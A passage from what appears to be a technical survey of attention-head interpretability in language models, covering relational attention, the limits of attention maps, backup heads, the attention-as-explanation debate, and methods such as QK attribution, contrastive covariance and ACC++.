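Heads that match tokens in very different ways can also send the same kind of content. Luger and colleagues also broke down what the rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 sends when it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution linked a feature for "the current token is a line break" at the attended position to an output feature for predicting a line break. The sound of the words determines where the head attends but isn't part of what it sends, so an ordinary induction head that had matched two identical words would send the same thing.

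Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or "aunt" with "uncle". The head that helps to answer multiple-choice questions also attends to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogues. In this head too, matching is separate from copying. Different pairs of features produce the match each time, but in the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the head always copied what was stored at the attended token.

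Induction heads don't all send the same thing, though. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the concept behind a multi-token word. The researchers gave models lists of words to reproduce and replaced the output of one group of heads or the other with its average. The token heads mattered for copying word for word, including random tokens, and the concept heads mattered for tasks that depend on meaning. Preliminary work on trained models by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, suggests that where a head attends and what it sends are related in practice.

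### Heads send content, not relations

The position of "gleam" receives "line break" but not "this came from a line that rhymes". The attended token's match score affects only the length of the vector, and the weight can't be recovered from that length alone, because a value of length 2 with a weight of 0.5 arrives as the same vector as a value of length 1 in the same direction with a weight of 1.

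Later layers can sometimes recover the relation from the directions in the residual stream where the content appears, because each head has its own output matrix and can write to its own directions. If a head attends only to subjects, anything in those directions describes a subject. But if a head attends to some tokens because they rhyme and to others because they are translations, its output may be the same in both cases.

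Altabaa and Lafferty designed relational attention to send the relation explicitly. A relational head computes its weights as usual but replaces the value with two other vectors:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \left( W_r\, r_{ij} + W_s\, s_j \right).$$

The relation vector $r_{ij}$ is a list of additional dot products between the two positions, each with its own query and key matrices. The symbol $s_j$ identifies the sender, for example by its position, without describing it in full. The learned matrices $W_r$ and $W_s$ convert $r_{ij}$ and $s_j$ into the head's output.

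Suppose one entry of $r_{ij}$ compares color and another compares shape, with 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the current object is a red square and the head attends to a red circle, an ordinary head might send "red" and "circle". The relational head instead sends (1, 0), plus a symbol such as "second object". A blue square and a blue circle also give (1, 0), so whatever later layers learn about one pair applies to the other.

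A relational head can also avoid the error with "keep". The relation vector could be (1, 0) between "in" and "keep", and (0, 1) between "at" and "keep". $W_r$ can turn the first entry into a higher logit for "mind" and the second into a higher logit for "bay". This works because the message now depends on both tokens.

### How well relational attention works

Altabaa and Lafferty replaced some ordinary transformer heads with relational heads. The mixed models needed fewer training examples than standard transformers on visual puzzles about whether objects are the same or different. The advantage was largest on a task that required comparing one relation with another. The mixed models also did better on math problems at every size tested. In image recognition, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.8% to 70.5% on the harder CIFAR-100, with about 15% fewer parameters.

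The gains in language modeling were smaller. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) cite a drop in perplexity from 16.94 to 16.09 for models with about 350 million parameters, and a smaller drop for larger models. To test whether relational heads help models learn grammar from little text, they trained models on 10 million words and evaluated them on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge. The best model with relational heads scored 70.66%, compared with 68.16% for the best standard transformer. The gains were largest for structural rules such as subject–verb agreement.

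Of the splits tested among 12 heads, six ordinary and six relational heads had the highest average score, 70.33%. Overall, the score fell as the share of relational heads grew. Grammar evidently depends on the content of words as well as on the relations between them.

The full relation vector also made no measurable difference at this scale. Brasoveanu and colleagues compared it with a simpler mechanism that multiplies each symbol by a single match score, without softmax:

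$$\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, s_j.$$

The simpler version did just as well with 10 million words of training text. It has the advantage of keeping each score attached to its own symbol. The full version adds relations and symbols separately, so if a head attends equally to two tokens, the sum doesn't show which relation belongs to which token. With 100 million words, the full version did better on six of seven benchmarks, but that result comes from a single pair of models. In another comparison, the full version's training failed.

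The evidence for relational heads in language models is therefore promising but limited. The standard and relational models differed in their feedforward networks, initialization and other details. Most of the experiments used only three training runs per setting. Altabaa and Lafferty had found that the simpler mechanism was no better than a standard transformer at language modeling, while Brasoveanu and colleagues found a gain of 2.5 points on BLiMP.

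### What an ordinary transformer can do instead

A standard transformer can work out a relation after the content has arrived, as with the "agreement error" feature that a feedforward network can compute once a head has copied the subject's number to the verb. Let $a$ be 1 if the verb is plural and $b$ be 1 if the subject is plural. Two units in the network are enough:

$$\max(a-b,\, 0) + \max(b-a,\, 0),$$

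which is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they don't. Later heads can then copy the result like any other content.

This takes an extra step, and the head has to send every property that the network needs to compare. A relational head can combine many properties in one dot product and send only the result. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore argue that standard transformers learn relations inefficiently, not that they can't represent them.

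The comparison also requires the head to attend mainly to one token. If it attends equally to a singular and a plural noun, $b$ is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 whether the verb is singular or plural. The network then can't determine whether the verb agrees with its subject, even though the subject is one of the two nouns.

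## What an attention map does and does not show

An attention map shows only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, not the information taken from each token or how later layers use it. Researchers still often start with maps because they are easy to extract and many look meaningful. In some heads, for example, most of the weight from an object goes to its verb.

### Grammatical relations in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether such patterns hold up over many sentences. They used a version of BERT with 144 heads, which can attend in both directions because BERT is trained to fill in missing words. The sentences came from the Wall Street Journal and were annotated to show which word each word depends on. For each word, they took the other word to which a head gave the largest weight as that head's prediction.

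Many grammatical relations hold between neighboring words, so a head that always attended to the next word would also score well. Clark and colleagues therefore compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed offset, such as "always guess the next word".

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
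| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations, with a single head | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Position can't explain the result for direct objects, but for nouns that modify other nouns, a head that had learned only to attend to the next word would have done just as well. Another head linked expressions that refer to the same thing, picking a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Matching the main word was correct 52% of the time, and a simple system of rules was correct 69% of the time.

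Clark and colleagues noted that they had highlighted the relations that heads capture best, and that no single head captures the whole structure of a sentence. The heads contain more information together. A small parser trained on the weights of all heads, along with word vectors, linked 77% of words correctly.

Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found that some heads tracked individual relations but none parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. They warned that attention weights may reveal little of the grammar that such models have learned. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) also compared heads with positional baselines, but in translation models. It found that a few specialized heads contribute most to the models' performance and that many of the others can be removed.

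Even if a head's attention pattern matched grammar perfectly, that wouldn't prove that the model uses the head for grammar. Later studies therefore changed heads and measured the effect. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified the output of three heads in Pythia 1B. This improved or maintained accuracy on the parts of BLiMP that test sentences like "What did the dog chase?", where "what" is the object of a later verb. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) removed heads and feedforward networks one at a time while a model transformed the syntax of sentences. Several heads contributed to each transformation, but none was indispensable. The feedforward networks, which don't appear on any attention map, accounted for 65% of the total effect.

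### A large weight on a small value

Token $j$ adds $\alpha_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ to the current position $i$, so the size of its contribution depends on the length of $W_{OV} x_j$ as well as on the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. If a head attends to a separator and to "dog", the separator may therefore contribute less than "dog" even when it has the larger weight.

| Token | Weight | $W_{OV} x_j$ | Contribution |
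|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.9 | (0.2, 0) | (0.18, 0) |
| dog | 0.1 | (0, 6) | (0, 0.6) |

The separator gets nine times as much attention as "dog" on the map, but "dog" contributes more than three times as much to the output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} W_{OV} x_j \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. They applied this to the separator token that ends each passage in BERT's input. Clark and colleagues had found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators, although they make up about one token in 64. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' contribution was small when measured by length. The more weight a separator got, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. This supports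 Clark and colleagues' guess that the separator lets a head do nothing, as an attention sink does.

For ordinary words, a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to the length of the vector it sent, with a correlation of −0.06. Rarer words tended to send longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, but rarity had almost no relation to weight. A map can therefore show "the" and a rare noun with equal weights when the noun contributes much more.

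Kobayashi and colleagues also used lengths to work out which German word a translation model had matched with each English word, and got more accurate pairs than they did from weights. The pairs also depended on the layer. In one example, the model had just read "a" and was about to produce "student". Earlier layers attended to "ein", the German for "a", and later layers to "Schüler", the German for "student", so using only the early layers would have paired "student" with the wrong word.

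Length is a better measure than weight, but it ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, or point in directions that later layers don't use. Neither weight nor length can distinguish a head that copies a word from one that suppresses it, as L10H7 in GPT-2 small does.

### A position holds more than its token

The columns of an attention map are labeled with tokens, but a head reads the residual stream at each position, which also contains whatever earlier layers have written there. In the example from Claude Haiku 3.5 where "Ivory" attends to an unrelated "a", someone who saw only the map might conclude that the head had made an error or that it favors articles, because the map doesn't show the Zambia features that an earlier head had written at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, lowered the weight to 0.10, about as much as replacing it with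 "Zambia" did, so the head was evidently responding to the country rather than to a particular word.

Luger and colleagues found the earlier head by searching for one that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the only previous word related to Zambia, and then checking what that head wrote. A second attention map helped explain the first, but only because they already knew which features to look for.

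### When other heads compensate

If changing a head barely affects the output, the head may be useless, or other parts of the model may make up for the change. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name changes that name's lead by only 0.28 from the original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

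Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, since a backup's effect grows when the main heads are gone. Ranking heads by this growth identified the known backups far better than any measure taken on the intact model. When the researchers froze the heads they had found, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal, the correct name's lead dropped sharply.

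Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across model families and sizes, especially for heads in later layers, though it was rarely complete. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it comes from components that already counteract the removed one in the intact model, not from anything that switches on after the removal. Suppose a head adds 5 to the right answer's lead and a later component subtracts 2 in response. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the lead falls by 3 instead of 5.

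To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed a signal in small steps while four models judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump, whereas a component that opposes the signal should change in a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 changed in a straight line, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test changed in a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three heads remain unexplained, so both kinds of compensation may exist. Either way, removing one head at a time can make each head look less important than it is.

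### Is attention an explanation?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace mostly studied an older design in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions, a single attention layer averages its output, and a final layer makes the prediction. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

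Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agree only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, averaged only 0.37. The correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. When they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for alternative weights, they often found very different ones that changed the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" in "what a waste of time". Putting high weight on "was" instead gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

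There were exceptions, such as a model that recognized diabetes in medical records from a few telltale words. Moving attention off those words did change its prediction. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients aren't a ground truth, that the model's own attention layer might never produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction can have several good explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so substituting arbitrary weights for one text at a time doesn't show that any real model would produce them. They also regarded attention as one possible explanation among several, so finding another doesn't necessarily rule it out.

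Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. When they gave all words equal weight, the F1 score on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there could hardly have mattered. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points. For diabetes, the weights on negative cases differed a lot between runs even without an adversary, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

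Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This was harder than changing the weights for one text at a time, but it worked. On film reviews, one model matched the original's F1 score even though its attention weights differed from the original's by, on average, more than half the maximum possible distance.

Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, without context. If the weights identify important words, they should help this model too. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

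| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. It usually did much worse with the alternative weights, except on the anemia task, where those weights also differed less from the original ones. So the original weights carry information about which words matter, but their usefulness to another model doesn't show how the original model reached its prediction.

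Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the inputs that caused the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a plausible explanation could be enough for some purposes, and that people would have to judge its plausibility. They agreed with Jain and Wallace that if the goal is a single faithful explanation, it is a problem when different attention weights give the same predictions, and their own experiments had produced such weights.

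The recurrent network probably explains part of the result. It mixes information between words before the attention layer, so the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste", just as the vector at "a" contained information about Zambia. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention, Jain and Wallace found a correlation with gradients of about 0.65 on the same film reviews. These models had only one attention layer, so compensation by later heads can't explain the result.

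### Newer evidence from transformers

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) extended the question to models that predict the next token. They added a constant to the match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised the attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and may have become worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But inserting commas at clause boundaries helped the models predict words 40 to 80 tokens later. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they get.

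Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the failures to improve occurred at distances of 40 to 90. They also changed all heads at once, which could have helped some and disrupted others.

Studies of single models found similar mismatches. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to classify elliptic curves, a type of equation, from a list of 128 numbers per curve. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, and 198 of 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest. Attention weights were a less reliable guide to which primes mattered. In one head of one model, position 11 had the highest attention weight, 0.101, but it wasn't among the ten positions with the largest effect on the answer. Position 31 had the largest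 effect, but its weight in that head was below 0.01. Even that effect was small, so the exact ranking of positions by effect is weak evidence.

In TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, how sharply a head focused its attention did not reliably indicate how much it affected the output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two first-layer heads that concentrate their attention equally strongly. Removing one had a large effect on the output, and removing the other had almost none.

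### Shifting attention in translation models

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models translate better when a head attends more strongly to a linguistic relation. English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. The test gives the model several translations that differ in one word, and the model passes if it assigns the highest probability to the right one.

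Maka and colleagues distinguish three things that people may mean by a head's function. A head can attend to a relation, the model can need it to do so, and the model can benefit if it does so more. A map shows only whether the head attends. To test for need, they would lower the weight to 0.01 and look for a drop in accuracy. To test for benefit, they raise it to 0.99. For a single target token, this means setting its score to

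$$s = \ln\Big(99 \sum_{r} e^{s_{ir}}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all other tokens. The other scores stay the same, so the remaining 1% of the attention keeps its proportions.

The table gives results for EuroLLM 1.7B, which started at 83.14% accuracy. In each case, the head attends from the position where the model is about to produce the German pronoun. The last column shows the gain when the researchers trained the head's query and key weights to produce this attention instead of forcing it.

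| Head | Attends to | Forced | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 4 | noun in the German text | +2.84 points | +2.72 |
| Layer 18, head 6 | noun in the German text | +3.00 | +2.25 |
| Layer 21, head 15 | English pronoun | +3.58 | +1.00 |

These gains show that attention to the right token can matter, which is evidence against treating attention maps as meaningless. General translation quality hardly changed after training.

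But many heads that already attended strongly to a relation made no difference to accuracy. Maka and colleagues varied the weight of two such heads from 0.01 to 0.99 and found no significant change in either direction. They suspect that other heads do the same job, which would be consistent with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. However, they didn't test this by changing several heads together, and the values these heads send may not matter for the task.

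A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret than a gain, because raising one weight to 0.99 takes attention away from every other token. The method also requires a known relation to test and a task that the model sometimes gets wrong. The changes in accuracy weren't statistically significant for formality and inflection, where the data didn't mark the relevant context.

Maka and colleagues also applied their method to sentences with two names, like the one about Mary and John. The largest gain came from forcing a head to attend from the end of the sentence to the *wrong* name, which increased the right name's lead by more than 57%. This head probably suppresses the names it attends to, as L10H7 does. Someone who saw only the map would probably have expected the opposite effect.

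### From a map to an experiment

An attention map can support a hypothesis about where a head's information comes from. A large weight identifies a candidate source, and the length of the vector it contributes shows whether that source could have much effect. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it does.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used attention maps to study how Pythia-14M learns to interpret ambiguous words, tracking how strongly each head attended to the word that settles the meaning. Some heads in layer 3 began to attend to that word at the same point in training that the model got better at the task. These heads may have caused the improvement, but the timing could have been a coincidence. The researchers then removed them, using other heads from the same layer as a comparison, and the model's performance fell.

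## Experiments on why a head attends to a token

To find out why a head attended to one token instead of another, researchers split the match score into parts, identify the parts that made it high, and change them to see whether the attention moves. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the parts. Removing the head can show only whether the model needs it.

### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues apply the algebra of feature pairs to real prompts, a method they call QK attribution. They first train a sparse autoencoder for each layer of the model. This is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each residual stream vector as a sum of a few of them. With $c$ for a constant vector and $e_i$ for the part that the features miss, the vector at the current position becomes

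$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + c + e_i,$$

and they write $x_j$ in the same way. Putting both sums into the match score and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of components. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms, and together they add up to the score. The researchers sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

They also need to know which heads to examine. Suppose a feature $s$ at position $j$ influences a feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer. The share of this influence that one head carries is

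$$a_s\, a_t \left( f_t^\top W_{OV} f_s \right) \alpha_{ij},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features. The share is large only if the head attends from $i$ to $j$ and also turns $s$ into something that points along $t$. Kamath and colleagues then apply QK attribution to the heads with the largest shares.

### Changing what matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the text seem to combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the token "Sally" only where between 3% and 10% of the model's heads compute their attention scores. This left the content those heads could send unchanged. The model then predicted common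 names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

They had to change so many heads because others seemed to compensate, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

In the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, two separate matches add up and the crossed pairs contribute little. A single product of one query measurement and one key measurement can't produce this pattern. With only one such product, if each match contributed 3, the two crossed contributions would have to multiply to 3 × 3 = 9, so they couldn't both be small. The head must therefore use at least two of its dimensions for this decision. This conclusion comes from the attributions, without an intervention.

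The model completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The attributions pointed to features for "opposite" at the query and features for adjectives at the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted "petit" itself and words with similar meanings, such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

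The clearest result came from the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The heads that retrieve the answer tend to attend to a "correct answer" feature at all times, and more strongly when the text calls for a choice between options. When Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature on the tokens of option B, "1945", and added it to those of option A, "1776", the model's answer changed to A. When they added the feature to option C instead, the answer changed to C.

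Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while the pair "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear sign that the model first works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the stated one.

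### What the largest terms leave out

The interventions confirm that these features matter on the chosen prompts. Kamath and colleagues describe the cases as first attempts, so the cases don't establish how often the largest terms predict an intervention's effect. The error terms can also hide part of the explanation. In the multiple-choice case, the "correct answer" feature seemed to come from features for "1945" and for the end of the war, but the researchers couldn't trace it further because of error terms.

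QK attribution explains attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing tokens. The method gives the terms for those tokens too, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates out some of the terms that softmax cancels by splitting each query and key into an average part and a token-specific part. This gives four terms like those that biases produce. In a head without rotary encoding, only two of them affect the attention pattern: the head's general preference for certain tokens and its matches between particular tokens. Few pairs of features interacted strongly, and in one example, one pair interacted much more strongly than all the others.

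Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained one dictionary of features for queries and one for keys in three layers of GPT-2 small. They trained the dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern after softmax rather than the scores before it, because much of the variation in scores is among tokens that get almost no attention, and features that reproduce this variation are wasted. A second round of training removed every feature pair that wasn't needed to reproduce the pattern.

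Training left only 25,000 to 51,000 of the roughly 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head in a layer. The reconstructed patterns remained close to the real ones, and using them in the model preserved almost all of its performance. Much of the reduction came from the 80% to 95% of features that never became active, since removing their pairs has no effect. Among pairs of active features, training removed 80% to 90%.

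The results agreed with what researchers already knew about some heads. A feature pair that matches names was the most active pair both in a head that copies names and in L10H7, which suppresses them. Another query feature was active on a large share of tokens and matched the marker at the start of the text, so it seems to make heads attend to the attention sink. But Wynrow and Sharkey could not make sense of many other features and pairs.

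### Comparing keys that differ in one property

Lee and colleagues use a method called contrastive covariance instead of autoencoders. A researcher chooses a property, and the method finds the directions that the head uses to match it.

Take a head of width 2 that looks for objects with the same color and size as the current one. Let color and size each be +1 or −1, and let the query be $q = (c, z)$, with $c$ for color and $z$ for size. Now compare two keys with the same size $z'$. One has the query's color, $k^+ = (c, z')$, and the other has the opposite color, $k^- = (-c, z')$. For each key, we multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key and arrange the products in a table. The difference between the two tables is

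$$q\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} c \\ z \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2c & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2cz & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If color and size are unrelated, $cz$ is +1 as often as −1, so it averages to zero over many queries. This leaves only the 2 in the corner, which links the query's color to the key's color. Size drops out because both keys have the same size.

Properties in a real head don't correspond to single entries, so Lee and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to the average difference. This writes the matrix as a sum of products, each combining one query direction and one key direction, with a singular value that gives its strength. They take the rank of the property to be the number of products needed to account for 99% of the sum of squared entries. The directions show where the head encodes the property.

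They first tested the method on a task where they knew the answer. A single head received 16 items, each with two hidden properties and a label. It then received a differently encoded description of one item's properties and had to return that item's label. The method recovered the correct rank of both properties as long as the head had more dimensions than the two properties needed together. When it had fewer, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions (superposition), and the recovered ranks were unreliable.

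Lee and colleagues also swapped the components they had found between the keys of the right item and another item. Swapping both properties moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping the same number of random directions moved much less of it.

### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one test, the prompt lists items from several categories and then names a category, such as fruits. Certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the items in that category. Lee and colleagues compared the keys of fruits with the keys of the other items to find the component for fruits.

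In another test, the prompt contains nine statements like "the jam is in box Z" and then asks which box the jam is in. A model can find the box by the word "jam" or by remembering the jam's place in the list, such as second. To isolate order, the researchers compared the box at the right place with the other boxes. That box also has the right word, so they used one fixed word to find the order component and tested it with different words. To isolate the word, they copied each prompt, replaced "jam" with another word such as "pen", and compared the box's keys in the two versions, where its place in the list was the same.

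| Property | Rank in Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| One category, such as fruits | 1 |
| Order of mention | usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the word | usually 9 or 10 |

The last two ranks vary between heads, but they level off as the number of items grows. Together, order and word identity take up at most about 13 of a head's 128 dimensions. This fits the earlier evidence that heads don't use all their dimensions for most of what they do.

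Swapping the category components between two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other. In the box test, swapping either order or word identity moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it, while random directions had almost no effect. The researchers ran the same kinds of swaps in Qwen but report ranks only for Llama.

The attention that doesn't move suggests that the heads also match on something else. Lee and colleagues estimated how much this contributes by splitting the query into an order part, a word part and a remainder, and computing the score from each. In their example, the remainder contributed to the scores. The order part also gave some score to one wrong box, and the word part gave some to another, which a map of the final weights could easily hide. The split depends somewhat on whether the researchers remove the order part or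 the word part first, because anything the two share counts towards the one removed first.

Contrastive covariance can find only properties that a researcher thinks to test, and these may not match the properties the model uses. In the toy task, Lee and colleagues defined each property as a single unit, but a head with enough dimensions split it into independent pieces.

### Reading candidate features from the weights

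The same decomposition works on a head's weights, without any text:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k} \sigma_r\, (x_i \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_j).$$

Each pair of singular vectors, $u_r$ for the query side and $v_r$ for the key side, may represent a pair of features that the head matches. Rescaling $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in ways that leave all scores unchanged doesn't affect these pairs.

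But these directions may not match the model's features, because singular vectors on the same side are always at right angles and features often aren't. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when singular vectors and features do align. They trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and a head that had to attend whenever one feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the two features lined up with one pair of singular vectors, and $W_{QK}$ had only one large singular value.

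They also proved a version of this result. Let the columns of $X$ be the features that can occur at the query, and let $x_1$ be the one that matters. The query-side singular vector then points along

$$u_1 \propto (X X^\top)^{-1} x_1,$$

and the same holds on the key side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$. If they are uneven, the direction is off by some amount. In the toy model, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 even when the features were almost as uneven as the most uneven ones found in GPT-2.

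Singular vectors could also align with features when the head had many pairs to match. With 20 pairs, the features that mattered became orthogonal to one another during training, so each could have its own singular vector. When there were more pairs than the head had dimensions, some features had to share a singular vector, but most singular vectors still aligned with features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested the hypothesis indirectly. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and these align with singular vectors, then a few terms of the sum should explain the token's lead over the others. They defined the lead as the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, which partly accounts for the competition between tokens. In Pythia-160M, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, one to four terms typically added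 up to the whole lead. When they rotated the singular vectors at random, the lead was no longer concentrated in a few terms.

The terms that mattered often had some of the smallest singular values, so keeping only a head's largest ones could discard the match. The small count can also mislead, because some terms are negative and a few positive ones can add up to the whole lead while many others cancel out. The result is consistent with alignment, but Franco and colleagues didn't examine the features of real models directly.

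### Tracing one prompt through the model

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses singular vectors to trace why heads attend where they do on a single prompt. The method, called ACC++, needs the model, the prompt and a threshold for what counts as attention, but not a trained autoencoder or a second prompt for comparison.

For a given head and pair of tokens, ACC++ writes the residual stream vector as the sum of what earlier heads and feedforward networks added to it. It then splits each contribution along the head's singular vectors. Each combination of an earlier component and a singular vector is a candidate cause, or signal. ACC++ removes the signals in order of their effect on the attention weight, largest first, until the weight falls below the threshold. For example, if "Mary" has a weight of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, the signals removed before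 the weight drops below 0.3 count as the cause. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the heads that produced those signals, and so on back to the start of the model.

ACC++ measures the attention weight after softmax, so it gives no credit to a signal that raises all tokens' scores equally. An earlier version, ACC, used a simpler linear measure and treated components and singular vectors separately. ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than ACC for the two-name sentences. The table gives averages per prompt.

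| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The researchers also removed some of the signals from the running model. This often measurably affected its performance at the task, although the residual stream hardly changed.

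A language model described what each signal means, based on the texts where it was strongest, and a language model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to do better than chance to pass, so many of those that passed may still be vague.

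Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small attends to the name that should come next. If that name was the second of the two names at the start of the sentence, four earlier heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9 matches on this mark. If the name came first, the mark can't identify it, and head 9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The descriptions distinguish these two cases, while the attention map would show the head attending to the right name in both.

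ACC++ sets its threshold by a rule of thumb, and it doesn't trace what causes a feedforward network to produce a signal.

### Learning the parts instead of computing them

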